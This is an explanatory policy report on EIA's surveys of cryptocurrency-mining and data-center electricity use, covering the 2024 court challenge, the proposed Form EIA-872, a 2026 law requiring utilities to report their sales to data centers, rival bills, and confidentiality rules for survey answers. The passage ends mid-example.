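In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas held that the facts EIA had offered probably fell "far short" of justifying emergency clearance. EIA's decision to use emergency clearance was therefore likely "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets courts set aside unreasonable agency decisions. The court said this finding alone showed that the plaintiffs were likely to win.

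The court relied heavily on compliance costs to find that the plaintiffs would suffer irreparable harm, because companies usually cannot recover such costs from the government. EIA's lawyers argued that the estimated half hour of work was trivial, but the court examined the form and called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

The order barred the government from requiring Riot and the Council's members to answer the survey and from collecting its data. The government also had to set aside any answers it already held. The order was to expire after 14 days, on 8 March, unless the court extended it or the government agreed to a longer period.

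### What the court never decided

All these findings were preliminary. The court made them one day after the plaintiffs filed suit, before the government had set out its full arguments in writing, and never issued a final judgment. The order is evidence of how a judge might react to a weak emergency claim, but it does not bind other courts.

The court did not explain its view of EIA's power under section 13. In one sentence of the order, it stated more broadly that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed on their claims, citing the pages of the complaint that include the objection to the machine and hash-rate questions. A data center fighting a future survey could quote that sentence, but it would carry little weight because all of the court's reasoning about the merits concerned the emergency.

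The court also gave no reasons on the other procedural complaints. It did not say whether approving the survey for too long made the control number invalid, or whether any invalidity began at the start or only after the 90th or 180th day. It did not decide how much an agency must consult companies before an emergency survey.

EIA has a reasonable answer to the objection about machines and hash rates. Its *Supporting Statement* described hash rate as directly proportional to electricity consumption. That is too simple, because newer machines do more computing with the same amount of power, but this difference explains why EIA would also ask about the machines' age. With both figures, EIA could check whether a company's reported electricity use was plausible. It could defend questions about the number and model of AI chips in the same way. An operator could reply that electricity meters already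 provide the consumption figure EIA needs, and no court settled that argument in the miners' case.

### EIA's retreat and the notice it promised

On 26 February, three days after the order, EIA told OMB by letter that it would drop the emergency survey and return to the ordinary process. In the letter, attached to his court filing *Supplemental Declaration by Joseph DeCarolis* (2024), DeCarolis wrote that the litigation would prevent EIA from collecting any answers before the end of winter. OMB approved the withdrawal the same day, according to a declaration by Mancini (2024), a senior OIRA official.

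The letter tied the emergency to the winter that was then ending, but the Sierra Club said the survey was meant to prevent outages and price spikes during the next winter. That is a better reason to want the data, but it makes skipping ordinary clearance harder to justify, because EIA could have completed that process before the next winter.

The two sides filed a *Notice of Agreement* (2024) on 1 March. EIA agreed to destroy every answer it had received or might still receive. The government paid $2,199.45 toward the plaintiffs' legal costs and admitted no wrongdoing. The plaintiffs dropped their challenge to the emergency survey but remained free to challenge any later one.

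EIA also agreed to replace its 9 February notice with a new one and take comments for another 60 days. If it then decided to survey miners, it would follow the ordinary steps. The agreement set no date for the new notice and did not require EIA to conduct a survey. EIA told Fortune (2024) that it hoped to work with mining companies to give the public a clear picture of their energy use.

It is unclear whether EIA ever published the replacement notice. The plaintiffs could have returned to court if they believed EIA had broken the agreement, but the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy* ends with the agreement.

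### How EIA could have avoided the defeat

The court explained only one ground on which the plaintiffs were likely to win, and ordinary clearance would have removed it. If EIA had published a 60-day notice on 24 January 2024 instead of requesting emergency approval that day, the comment period would have ended on 24 March. If EIA had then spent two months revising the form, and had sent it to OMB and published the second notice on 24 May, OMB's 60 days would have ended on 23 July. EIA could have sent out the survey in August, well before the next winter.

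EIA could have waited without losing the winter's figures, because companies keep their electricity bills and utilities keep meter data. It could have asked in August how much power each site had used in January. Officials could not have used the answers during the cold snap, but EIA had not planned to publish anything by then.

A small trial would have exposed the problem with the burden estimate. EIA could have tested the form on up to nine miners without OMB's approval, because the Act requires approval only for surveys of ten or more people. If a few of the miners had needed a full working week to complete the form, EIA could have shortened it or given OMB a more accurate estimate. A trial would also have given EIA some evidence that it had consulted the industry.

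EIA could have eased some of the companies' fears about disclosure by promising to keep their answers confidential. A strict promise would have prevented EIA from publishing a site's consumption or passing it to regulators. A narrower promise might have been enough, such as keeping machine counts and hash rates confidential while publishing each site's annual electricity use.

If EIA still wanted emergency approval, it needed to show what decision the data would inform that winter and who would make it. It also should have kept to the 90-day limit, which would have ended the approval on 23 April. Answers were due on the last Friday of each month, so EIA would have received only two reports from each company, in February and March. This makes emergency clearance a poor way to set up regular reporting, even in a real emergency.

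Companies could still have sued over the survey if it had gone through ordinary clearance. But without their best argument, they would have had to contest EIA's authority to ask the questions. EIA would probably have won on questions about a large mining site's electricity use.

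## EIA's data-center surveys, from the 2018 pilot to the 2026 proposal

EIA first tried to measure data centers separately as part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, but only nine of the 50 sites it approached answered. It ran voluntary pilots in 2026 and then, on 27 November, proposed an annual survey of every data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. As of early December 2026, EIA had not made clear whether companies would have to answer the survey.

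### The 2018 pilot

The Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey covers offices, shops, hospitals and similar buildings. EIA did not publish figures for data centers as a separate building type, and it used the 2018 survey to test whether it could. It took 50 buildings from a list kept by CoStar, a company that sells commercial property data.

The Congressional Research Service counts nine responses to the pilot. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) gives the response rate as 26%, less than half the rate in the main survey. Nine responses from 50 buildings would be 18%, so EIA probably left about 15 buildings out of its calculation, perhaps because they turned out not to be data centers. Each completed response took about twice as many contacts as in the main survey, and respondents left many questions blank.

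Companies could refuse to take part because EIA collected building information through voluntary interviews with owners, managers or tenants. If a company refused, EIA also did not get the energy suppliers' billing data it usually falls back on, because in 2018 it requested that data only for buildings whose representatives had given an interview.

EIA also had a problem with its frame, the list used to select survey respondents. A property database makes a poor frame for data centers because it can identify a building without identifying the company that runs the computers inside, and it may classify an office tower with a large server room as an office. EIA concluded that it would need a high-quality frame and the industry's cooperation to publish valid statistics.

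A legal duty to answer would make operators more likely to cooperate, but it would do little to improve the survey frame, since EIA cannot send a form to a site it doesn't know about. It also might not prevent blank answers like these. An operator facing a penalty will probably return the form but may still lack the submeter readings that a question calls for.

### The voluntary pilots of 2026

Tristan Abbey became EIA's Administrator in September 2025 and by December was talking publicly about collecting data on data centers. He told Reuters in March 2026 that the pilots were "a data exploration exercise". He said the early questions would cover backup power and the fuels it runs on, and that EIA would expand to more states before launching a full survey.

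EIA used web forms in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. An interviewer can find out why a company cannot answer a question, and a web form shows whether respondents understand the questions without help. But because the method varied by region, EIA would struggle to tell whether a better response rate in Virginia came from the interviews or from the companies there.

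EIA asked each of the 196 companies about at least one data center in its region. A company with 20 sites in Texas could report on only one, so EIA cannot add up the answers to get a total for Texas. If companies could choose which site to report, some may have picked their most efficient one.

In his letter to Senator Warren of 9 April, written for EIA (2026), Abbey listed the topics:

- annual electricity consumption and on-site generation
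- the type of data center, its floor area and the year of construction
- PUE and "server metrics", which he did not define
- cooling systems and other core infrastructure

EIA gave each site only a subset of the questions, suited to its location, which kept the forms short but makes it harder to compare regions. Abbey wrote that the results would not count as official statistics, though EIA could use them in published research.

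EIA asked for the first answers by May 2026. It planned a second round with a revised questionnaire in at least three more states, which Abbey did not name. It expected to finish both rounds by 30 September, but it is unclear whether it did. Voltgrid News had found no published results from the pilots by 28 November, so outsiders could not tell whether companies had cooperated better than in 2018.

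Those results matter for judging the national survey. If many companies left the PUE question blank, for example, EIA would need to drop it or explain it better. OMB asks agencies to describe their tests and expected response rates when they submit a statistical survey for approval, so some of this information may become public when EIA does so.

### How firm was the promise of a mandatory survey?

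Abbey wrote that EIA would evaluate the pilots and that "we currently plan to develop a mandatory survey(s)" through the ordinary notice-and-comment process. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced the plan on 15 April as a response to the request she and Senator Hawley made in March.

The senators can claim some credit, because Abbey put the word "mandatory" in writing after they asked for it. But he had told Reuters about his plan for a full survey the day before they sent their letter. He also wrote only that EIA planned to develop a mandatory survey, which left it free to choose a voluntary one later.

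The senators had asked which information EIA would seek from data centers and which from utilities, and whether it would commit to annual reporting and to making information on power consumption public. Abbey described what the pilots covered but made no commitment on those points. EIA's November proposal settled one of them by proposing an annual survey.

### What EIA proposed on 27 November

The questionnaire for the new survey, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, is Form EIA-872. EIA would first run the survey in 2027, asking about energy use in 2026. The survey is part of EIA's commercial energy statistics program, which the agency is moving from surveys every few years to annual ones.

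EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and to spend 12,200 hours doing so, at a cost of $94.94 an hour. That gives:

12,200 hours ÷ 1,400 responses = 8.7 hours per response

12,200 hours × $94.94 = $1,158,268 a year

The new estimate is 17 times the half hour that EIA allowed for each monthly cryptocurrency form, and more than four times what it expects manufacturers to spend on their annual form. EIA seems to be making a serious attempt to avoid the earlier mistake, but nobody can test the estimate without seeing the questions.

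The 8.7-hour estimate also depends on what counts as a respondent. If each response covers one facility, the estimate is plausible for an operator that already keeps good records. If a cloud company has to report 50 facilities in one response, it would have about ten minutes for each. EIA wants facility-level data, which suggests one response per site, but a company with 50 sites would then count as 50 respondents.

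Voltgrid News quotes EIA as planning to collect "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics", but found no list of questions in the notice. That description could cover most of the pilots' topics but commits EIA to almost none of them. The table compares what the senators requested with what EIA has disclosed.

| Subject | Senators' request, March 2026 | Pilots, as described in April | Form EIA-872, as reported in November |
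|---|---|---|---|
| Annual electricity use | Yes | Yes | Energy consumption, for the previous year |
| Hourly use and peak demand | Yes | Not listed | Not specified |
| On-site generation | Asked whether EIA would cover it | Yes | Not specified |
| AI servers separately from general cloud computing | Yes | Server metrics only | Not specified |
| Prices, deposits and grid upgrade costs | Yes | Not listed | Not specified |
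| Duty to answer | Yes | No, but planned for a later survey | Not specified |
| Publication | Yes | Research reports possible | National totals and other aggregates |

The draft form would fill most of these gaps. When seeking comments on its coal survey, EIA has posted the draft form beside the Federal Register notice on its online list of surveys, so that list is the obvious place to look for the data-center questionnaire. Commenters need the form because a broad phrase such as "operational characteristics" could cover anything from staffing hours to the number of chips a site runs.

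### Would companies have to answer?

Abbey's letter is the best evidence that EIA intends to make the survey mandatory. EIA is also using ordinary clearance this time, which allows mandatory questions. The new annual survey of manufacturers, also part of EIA's move to yearly data, is mandatory.

The main reason to doubt that the survey would be mandatory is that EIA describes Form EIA-872 as the annual part of its commercial statistics, and it has traditionally let the owners and managers of commercial buildings decline to answer. According to Voltgrid News, the notice cites the Paperwork Reduction Act, which cannot make a survey mandatory.

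It is therefore not yet clear that the survey will be mandatory. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to tell respondents whether they must answer, so EIA will have to do so in the final form or its instructions. Supporters of a mandatory survey can submit comments by 26 January 2027 asking EIA to state explicitly that responses are required.

If EIA chose a voluntary survey and got the same 26% response rate as in 2018, it would receive about 364 forms. Refusals by a few large operators could leave out more electricity use than refusals by hundreds of small ones. The Harvard-led estimate of electricity use at 403 hyperscale sites is nearly half of Berkeley Lab's 2023 estimate for all US data centers. The estimates use different methods, but they suggest how much of the national total EIA could miss if a handful of cloud companies declined.

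### Leased space, on-site power and AI

Under EIA's proposed definition, either a whole colocation building or a single hall that one company leases inside it might count as a data center. Press accounts of the proposal do not explain which company would report.

EIA's total depends on who reports. Suppose a colocation center has 20 MW of IT design capacity and leases 5 MW to one AI developer. If the landlord reports the whole building and the developer reports its own hall, EIA would count the 5 MW twice and get 25 MW. A 15 MW building with 30 tenants of 0.5 MW each would have to report if the 1 MW threshold applies to buildings, but nobody there would have to report if it applies to tenants.

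EIA addressed the pilots to companies "operating data center facilities", and the general duty in section 13 applies to those who own or operate premises. This wording suggests that the landlord would be the respondent for a typical colocation center. EIA would then have to ask the tenants separately about their servers or accept blanks in that part of the form.

On-site generation is easier to handle. The pilots covered it, and EIA has little reason to leave it out of a national survey, but the questions need careful wording. The campus described earlier uses 100 MW and gets 40 MW of that from its own gas turbines. Over a year at that level, it would use 876,000 MWh but buy only 525,600 MWh from the utility. A form that asked only about purchased electricity would miss the other 350,400 MWh, but if EIA added the energy in the turbines' gas to the campus's total electricity use, it would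 count the same energy twice.

Abbey did not mention a question about AI in his April letter. EIA could approximate the comparison the senators wanted by asking how many servers contain AI chips and how much power they can draw. A direct question about energy used for AI would be harder to answer because operators may run AI and other work on the same machines.

### The earliest lawful start

If EIA took no time at all over any step under its own control, the timetable for getting OMB's approval would be:

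- **26 January 2027:** the first comment period ends.
- **27 January:** EIA publishes its second notice and sends the survey to OMB.
- **26 February:** the second comment period ends.
- **1 March:** OMB approves the survey on the next working day, and EIA sends it out.

EIA therefore could not realistically begin the survey lawfully before 1 March 2027, assuming OMB does not approve it over a weekend. If OMB used its full 60 days, approval would come around 28 March.

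EIA will almost certainly take longer, because it has to consider the comments before it submits the form. For its annual survey of manufacturers, EIA published the first notice, *EIA's Agency Information Collection Extension with changes*, in February 2026 and the next on 5 May, 66 to 93 days later. If the data-center survey follows the same interval, its second notice would come in February 2027 and OMB's decision between early March and late April.

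The manufacturers' survey was then due to begin in the fall, several months after the second notice. With a similar gap, the first data-center forms would go out in the summer of 2027 or later, which still fits EIA's plan to conduct the survey that year. Major changes to the questions or a lawsuit could delay it further.

### What an annual figure can show

EIA could calculate a site's load factor from its annual electricity use and capacity, instead of assuming 55% or 80%. If the form also included the energy that reached the computing equipment, EIA could check the operator's reported PUE.

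Researchers could also check their current models against annual totals. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates future electricity use from shipments of computing equipment, the power each device uses and simulations of cooling. Its main projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of US electricity, with scenarios ranging from 9.5% to 15.3%. If the model overstates how hard operators run their servers, measured totals for 2026 would show the error years before 2030.

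Virginia's figures show a similar need for survey data. The Harvard-led study estimated that its 142 hyperscale sites in Virginia used about 15% of the electricity sold in the state, according to Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*, while Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, estimated that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold. Both figures can be right, because Dominion included smaller data centers and counted only its own sales. EIA's survey could show how much the smaller sites add, but EIA has promised only national statistics, which would not give the amount for Virginia.

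The figures will also go out of date quickly. Growth from Berkeley Lab's estimate of 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 to the projected 649 in 2030 would average about 20% a year. At that rate, the 2026 total, which EIA collects in 2027, would be about a sixth below the 2027 total. A campus that opened in January 2027 would not appear until the 2028 survey.

### Why the senators asked for hourly and peak data

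Grid planners have to supply a site at its busiest moment, which an annual total does not reveal. Three data centers could each use 481,800 MWh in a year, an average of 55 MW, and place very different demands on the grid:

- A site serving a steady stream of users draws 55 MW all year.
- A site that runs large jobs in bursts draws 100 MW for 55% of the hours and almost nothing in between.
- A new campus draws 20 MW in January and grows steadily to 90 MW by the end of December.

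A utility that planned for 55 MW would badly underestimate the second and third. EIA could fix much of this by adding one question to the annual form about the site's highest demand and when it occurred. Operators can usually find the utility's figure on their bills, although a site with its own generators would have to combine it with the generators' output. EIA says it will produce statistics on "electricity demand", which might mean peak power or simply consumption.

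Even a peak figure for every site would not be enough to calculate a region's peak, because sites can peak at different times. Two data centers that each reach 100 MW, one on an August afternoon and the other on a January morning, may never draw 200 MW together. A planner who added their peaks would build too much. Only readings for the same hours show the sites' combined demand and whether they cut their use when the grid is short of power.

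Hourly reporting would require far more data, about 12.3 million readings a year for 1,400 sites. Companies could upload the readings as files, so the work need not grow in proportion, but EIA would have to check for missing hours, different time zones and meters that cover only part of a campus. An annual form is a reasonable start if the aim is a reliable national total.

The senators also wanted to check whether seven technology companies were keeping a White House pledge, signed on 4 March 2026, to supply or pay for the generation their data centers need and to cover the cost of grid upgrades. Annual consumption data do not show who paid for those upgrades, so the letter from Senator Warren's office also requested prices, deposits and upgrade costs, which appear in utilities' contracts and accounts. EIA's notice for the manufacturers' survey expressly includes energy spending, but the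 reported description of Form EIA-872 mentions only consumption and site characteristics.

EIA could get hourly meter readings and the cost of connecting each customer from utilities and ask operators only about equipment and generation on their own side of the meter.

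## Requiring utilities to report their sales to data centers

Utilities measure how much electricity each large customer buys in order to bill them. Asking utilities avoids two problems that weakened EIA's 2018 pilot, because EIA already has a list of the companies that sell electricity and those companies are used to answering its surveys. In late 2026 Congress took this approach in section 2114 of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which requires new reporting on data centers' electricity use. The section's usefulness as a source of facility-level data depends on whether utilities must report a figure for each site or one total for all their data-center customers.

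### What utilities already report

Form EIA-861 is EIA's annual survey of the companies that sell and deliver electricity. In a Federal Register notice of August 2025, EIA expected 1,735 companies to file the full form each year and 1,692 small ones to file a shorter version. The full form covers retail sales, distribution, transmission, generation, and programs that encourage customers to save electricity or shift when they use it. A sample of about 650 companies also reports sales and revenue for each customer class every month.

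A utility reports its total sales to each customer class, so the form does not list sales to individual customers. Data centers normally count as commercial customers, but a utility that classifies customers by rate schedule instead of line of business might report a very large one as industrial. Two identical data centers in neighboring territories could then be in different classes, and a researcher who studied only commercial sales would miss one of them.

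The class totals still show roughly where data centers are growing. Researchers for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) cited EIA's finding that growth in commercial demand between 2019 and 2023 came mostly from a few states, such as Virginia and Texas, while commercial demand elsewhere was flat or falling. But the Texas figure also includes cryptocurrency miners, and neither state's figure identifies individual buildings.

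EIA also collects hourly demand figures from the 63 balancing authorities that match electricity supply and demand across the contiguous United States. These reports provide the hourly detail that Form EIA-861 lacks, but they combine the demand of every customer in an area.

EIA could already ask utilities for more data without a new law, because section 13 of the 1974 Act covers energy suppliers of any size. Section 2114 matters mainly because it requires EIA to do so.

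### How the Act passed

The Senate passed the Act on 19 November 2026 by 62 votes to 33. Josh Hawley, who had urged EIA to survey data-center operators, was one of two Republicans who voted against it (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House approved it on 1 December, by 249–176 according to news reports. The President signed it on 3 December (White House, 2026, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*).

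H.R. 2347 began as a bill about the tax treatment of certain compensation payments, and LegiPlex records that the House passed it by voice vote on 27 April. Libnanews' *États-Unis : qui paiera le raccordement électrique des centres de données ?* reports that senators kept the tax provisions and added the much larger energy and permitting bill. Anyone looking for the electricity provisions therefore needs the Senate's version, because the April version contains nothing about electricity.

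The text released on 30 September gave FERC 270 days to revise its policy on transmission charges under section 2107, but the version the Senate passed gave it 90 days. Section 2114 may have changed too, so anyone relying on it should quote the signed law rather than the September draft.

### Which customers count as data centers

The September text defined a "data center entity" as an end-user, or a group of end-users at the same location, whose primary purpose is to house equipment that processes, stores or transmits digital data. According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the covered uses include AI training, answering AI users' requests, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining. The definition excludes computing equipment that only supports a facility with another main purpose. A hospital's server room would therefore stay in the commercial class, but a separate building for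 the hospital's servers might not.

The reference to a group of end-users would let a utility treat all the small tenants in a colocation center as one data center. The landlord often holds the only utility account, so the utility would have a single figure for the building anyway.

Legal 500 mentions no minimum size in this definition, although the Act's separate rules on who pays for new grid equipment start at 20 MW. If there is no minimum, a utility would have to identify even its small data centers. It would probably recognize a 200 MW campus from the application for service, but a 300 kW data center in a business park might look like any other account, and the utility would have to ask the customer how the site is used.

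Before changing the form, EIA could test how well utilities can identify data centers among their customers. Its August 2025 notice allowed for 100 interviews a year to test new terms and questions for its electricity surveys. Without a clear rule for mixed buildings, one utility might count a whole office tower as a data center while another left out a similar tower, and their totals would not be comparable.

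### One total or a figure for each site?

The Act requires utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet Edwards cites from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's four sponsors. Data centers themselves therefore have nothing to file under this provision.

"Separately" most naturally means apart from sales to other customers. Form EIA-861 already divides sales into classes, so EIA could comply by adding a fifth class for data centers and collecting one total from each utility. Listing individual sites would require a new part of the form, with names or addresses. A sponsor seeking votes by promising to hold data centers accountable would have had good reason to advertise such a list.

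A single total seems more likely than a separate line for each site, though a senator's summary of a bill is not conclusive. The September definition is some evidence for separate lines, because it describes a unit at one location. But Congress would need much the same definition to tell utilities which sales to include in a total.

The wording of the signed law can determine how detailed the reports must be. If it requires sales "for each data center entity", utilities must report sales separately for every site or group of co-located customers. If it requires total sales to data center entities, or adds data centers to the list of customer classes, one figure per utility is enough. Requiring utilities to report by state would add little detail, because a large utility can serve dozens of data centers in one state.

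Even if Congress required utilities to report only totals, EIA could still ask them for figures for individual sites under section 13. It would have to justify the extra questions to OMB, and utilities could object that Congress had just considered the subject and chosen to require only totals. EIA would answer that a law requiring one report does not usually forbid an agency from using its older powers to request another, unless the law says so.

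The first full year of sales that utilities can report reliably may be 2027, and they would file those figures in 2028. If EIA had published a notice of the change to Form EIA-861 on the day the President signed the Act, the two comment periods required for OMB's approval would have run until early March 2027. Utilities would also need to identify their data-center customers. A deadline in the signed text could force EIA to move faster.

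Asking about data centers only on the full form could leave a gap, because small utilities complete that form once every eight years and file a short form in between. EIA estimates some of the figures missing from the short form. This works tolerably for a few thousand homes, but the estimates would miss a data center that opened two years after a utility's last full report. Gaining a 100 MW customer would probably make a utility too large for the short form, but gaining a 5 MW customer might not, so EIA would need to put the data-center question on both forms.

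### When a total reveals one customer

Suppose a utility serves a single data center and reports sales of 900 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 900,000 MWh, to the data-center class. Anyone who knows that the utility has only one such customer can calculate its average draw:

900,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 103 MW

The site's peak would be about 128 MW at a load factor of 80%, or about 187 MW at 55%. The total has become facility-level data, even though the utility never named the facility.

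If EIA also collected revenue for the new class, as its monthly form does for the existing ones, the data could reveal the price a customer pays. For example, if a utility with only one data-center customer reported $54 million in revenue from sales of 900 million kilowatt-hours, that customer would be paying an average of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many companies would mind disclosure of their price more than disclosure of their electricity use.

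If another utility sells the same 900 GWh to 40 data centers, the average is 22.5 GWh each, or a steady draw of 2.6 MW. But one site could be using 861 GWh while the other 39 use 1 GWh each. An outsider would need another source, such as each site's connection capacity, to tell this case from an even split.

If a utility serves two data centers, the public would learn only their combined use, but either company could subtract its own purchases from the total to find its competitor's. Year-to-year changes can also reveal roughly how much electricity a new data center uses. If the total for 40 customers rose from 900 to 1,400 GWh in the year that a 100 MW campus opened, most of the extra 500 GWh probably went to the campus.

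If a sales figure would identify one customer, EIA can withhold it from publication but would still receive it. Utility sales totals are a poor guide to individual facilities' electricity use in places like Northern Virginia, where one utility serves many data centers. A single customer may also have several sites, so 900 GWh sold to one cloud company could have gone to three campuses.

### What the seller's records miss

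If a data center generates its own power, no sale takes place, so the new class would not include that electricity. EIA can get some of the missing data from its power plant surveys, which cover generation and fuel. In one supplement, some plants outside the utility sector also report where their electricity went. Someone would still have to match the plant to the data center, which is harder if a separate company owns the plant.

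A data center can also connect directly to a large power station. Talen Energy sold a data-center campus beside its 2,520 MW Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to Amazon Web Services for about $650 million. The grid operator PJM then asked FERC to let the plant supply the site with 480 MW instead of 300 MW, but FERC refused in November 2024, according to Mondaq's *From Rejection To National Rulemaking*. Even at 300 MW, a year of continuous supply would be about 2.6 million MWh. The local utility's sales might include none of this electricity. The plant's owner might have to report it as a retail sale, depending on the contract's terms and how EIA applied its instructions.

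In states where customers can choose their supplier, one company may sell the electricity while another delivers it, and both report to EIA. If each recorded the same 900 GWh under "data centers", adding the two figures would count it twice. If a site changed suppliers in July, its use would be split between two sellers' totals, and neither would show a full year. EIA could match the parts if both sellers identified the site, for example by meter number, but not if each reported only a total.

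Electricity use by individual tenants is even harder for utilities to report, because in leased buildings the utility usually knows only the landlord. If three AI developers share a building that used 900 GWh, the utility cannot tell how much each used and may not know their names.

### Bills that would question operators directly

Senator Dick Durbin introduced S. 4213 on 25 March 2026, the same day that Senators Hawley and Warren wrote to EIA. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would require operators of data centers with a peak demand of at least 25 MW to report every year on each facility's monthly energy use, average PUE and method of any behind-the-meter generation, with a projection for at least the next five years. Companies planning to build or expand a site of that size would have to file projections too. Durbin also had the proposal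 drafted as a U.S. Senate amendment to S. 1383, a bill about a veterans' advisory committee.

The monthly figures would show a site's growth, which an annual utility total hides. But the bill defines energy use as electricity "and other forms of energy consumed on site". An operator with gas turbines might therefore count the gas as well as the electricity made from it. An operator might also argue that a campus of four 20 MW buildings is four data centers, each below the 25 MW reporting threshold.

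Operators would report to their state if it had a program to collect the data, and otherwise to the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Secretaries of Energy and Agriculture. States would pass on only anonymous, combined figures, so federal officials would get an individual site's report only where the state had no program. Local governments could request the reports on sites that affect them, and the public would see regional totals.

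The federal fine would be $20,000 for each day that an operator negligently failed to comply, or $7.3 million over a year. That is about 50% more than the maximum fine for refusing an EIA survey. The fine would apply only to reports owed to the federal government, and states with their own programs could decide whether to impose fines.

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's Clean Cloud Act would apply to data centers and cryptocurrency mines with more than 100 kW of installed computing equipment, according to congress.wiki's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*. EPA and EIA would collect electricity and emissions data for facilities and utilities, and would publish figures for individual facilities. Representative Stephen Cohen introduced the House version in November 2025, and congress.wiki's summary of it also lists owners and utilities among those who would have to report.

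| | Section 2114 | S. 4213 | Clean Cloud Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Utilities | Operators | Facility owners and utilities |
| Smallest site | No minimum in the September definition | 25 MW peak demand | Above 100 kW of computing equipment |
| Detail | Sales to data centers, probably one total per utility | Monthly energy use for each site | Electricity data for each facility and utility |
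| Public figures | Depends on the signed text and EIA's practice | Regional totals | Figures for individual facilities |

Collecting data from both operators and utilities would let an agency compare an operator's claimed purchases with the utility's bills. If an operator reported buying 700,000 MWh for a site and the utility reported selling it 900,000 MWh, the agency would know to ask about the difference. The Clean Cloud Act also charges fees for emissions, which gives operators a reason to understate their electricity use. The fees also give opponents a reason to vote against the whole bill. Senator Whitehouse later co-sponsored the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which requires only utilities to report.

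## What the government may do with survey answers

EIA plans to protect the answers to its data-center survey under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (44 U.S.C. §§ 3561–3583), according to Voltgrid News. Before Congress passed the first version of the Act in 2002, other federal agencies, including antitrust prosecutors, could ask EIA for a single company's data.

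### When prosecutors could ask for EIA's files

The 1974 laws that let EIA demand data also let it share that data. Under section 12 of the Federal Energy Administration Act, EIA could give companies' confidential information to other federal agencies "for official use upon request", to congressional committees, and to a court that ordered its disclosure. The agencies had to keep the information from the public, but they could use it in their own investigations.

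In the late 1970s, EIA ordered 27 energy companies to report detailed financial data on a new form. It planned to share the answers on request with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law. Eight companies sued, arguing that the form was really an antitrust investigation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware ruled against them in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979), reasoning that sharing data within the government did not endanger trade secrets because the receiving agency also had to keep them confidential. That reasoning did not address the concern that the government could use the data to prosecute the companies.

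The companies' last appeal failed in 1981, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*. In a dissent that had no legal force, Justice Lewis Powell noted that the companies had to answer 7,200 separate requests for information and warned that EIA's power should not become "a blanket discovery authority" for antitrust enforcers.

The Delaware court had held only that EIA was allowed to share the data. According to EIA's later account, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 20 March 1991, concluding that the 1974 Act required EIA to give company-specific data to any federal agency that requested it for official use, including law enforcement. Under that interpretation, EIA could not promise a company that its answers would not be used in an enforcement case.

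The *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* made such a promise possible, and the 2018 Act replaced it with similar provisions. Congress was concerned about statistics across the whole government, and its findings in the U.S. Code state that declining trust in confidentiality makes data less accurate and complete. The Act also lists the sharing provisions of the energy laws, including section 12, and bars EIA from using them to disclose protected answers in identifiable form for nonstatistical purposes.

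### How the pledge works

The Act protects an answer if an agency acquires it under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. EIA makes the pledge before it collects the data, normally in the form's instructions, and designates the answers for statistical use only. The wording of the final Form EIA-872 will therefore matter more than press accounts of the proposal.

The definitions in the U.S. Code (2023) determine what EIA can do with survey answers. Nonstatistical purposes include releasing an answer under the Freedom of Information Act and any administrative, regulatory or law enforcement use of identifiable data that affects a particular respondent's rights, privileges or benefits.

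Survey answers remain in "identifiable form" after the company's name is deleted if someone could still reasonably infer the respondent's identity, even indirectly. For example, a record of a 500 MW data center in a rural county would usually identify its operator.

EIA can disclose an answer for a nonstatistical purpose only if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it. Whose consent EIA needs may be unclear, because the Act defines a respondent as either the company that supplies the information or the company the information is about. If a landlord reports a tenant's electricity use, EIA would be wise to get consent from both.

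An employee or agent who has sworn to follow these rules commits a felony if they willfully disclose an answer knowing that the Act prohibits it. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both. Accidentally publishing a figure that reveals an answer would not be a felony under the Act, but EIA still has a duty to prevent it.

### Hiding one company inside a table

A published total can nearly reveal one company's answer even when it covers three companies. Suppose three companies in a state each run one data center, using 900, 80 and 20 GWh a year. If EIA published the state's total of 1,000 GWh, the company using 80 GWh could subtract its own figure and learn that the other two used 920 GWh together. That is about 2% more than the largest company used.

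Statistical agencies often test for this with a percentage rule. Under a 10% rule, the companies other than the two largest must together use at least 10% as much electricity as the largest. Here they use only 20 GWh, less than the required 90, so the agency would suppress the total, usually by printing a letter in its place.

Suppressing one cell is often not enough. If the table also gave a regional total of 5,000 GWh and the other three states' figures of 2,200, 1,100 and 700 GWh, anyone could subtract those three from the total to get the missing 1,000. The agency would therefore suppress a second state's figure, perhaps the 700 GWh. Readers would then know only that the two hidden states used 1,700 GWh between them.

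EIA (2003) issued a policy on suppressing sensitive cells in the electric power data it collects under a pledge of confidentiality. A national total from 1,400 data centers would rarely need suppression, but a table by state and type of on-site generation might need a lot, which limits how much local detail EIA can publish.

### Three requests for one answer

Suppose an operator reports on Form EIA-872, under a pledge, that one of its sites used 700,800 MWh in 2026. An AI regulator, FERC and a federal prosecutor each ask EIA for the figure.

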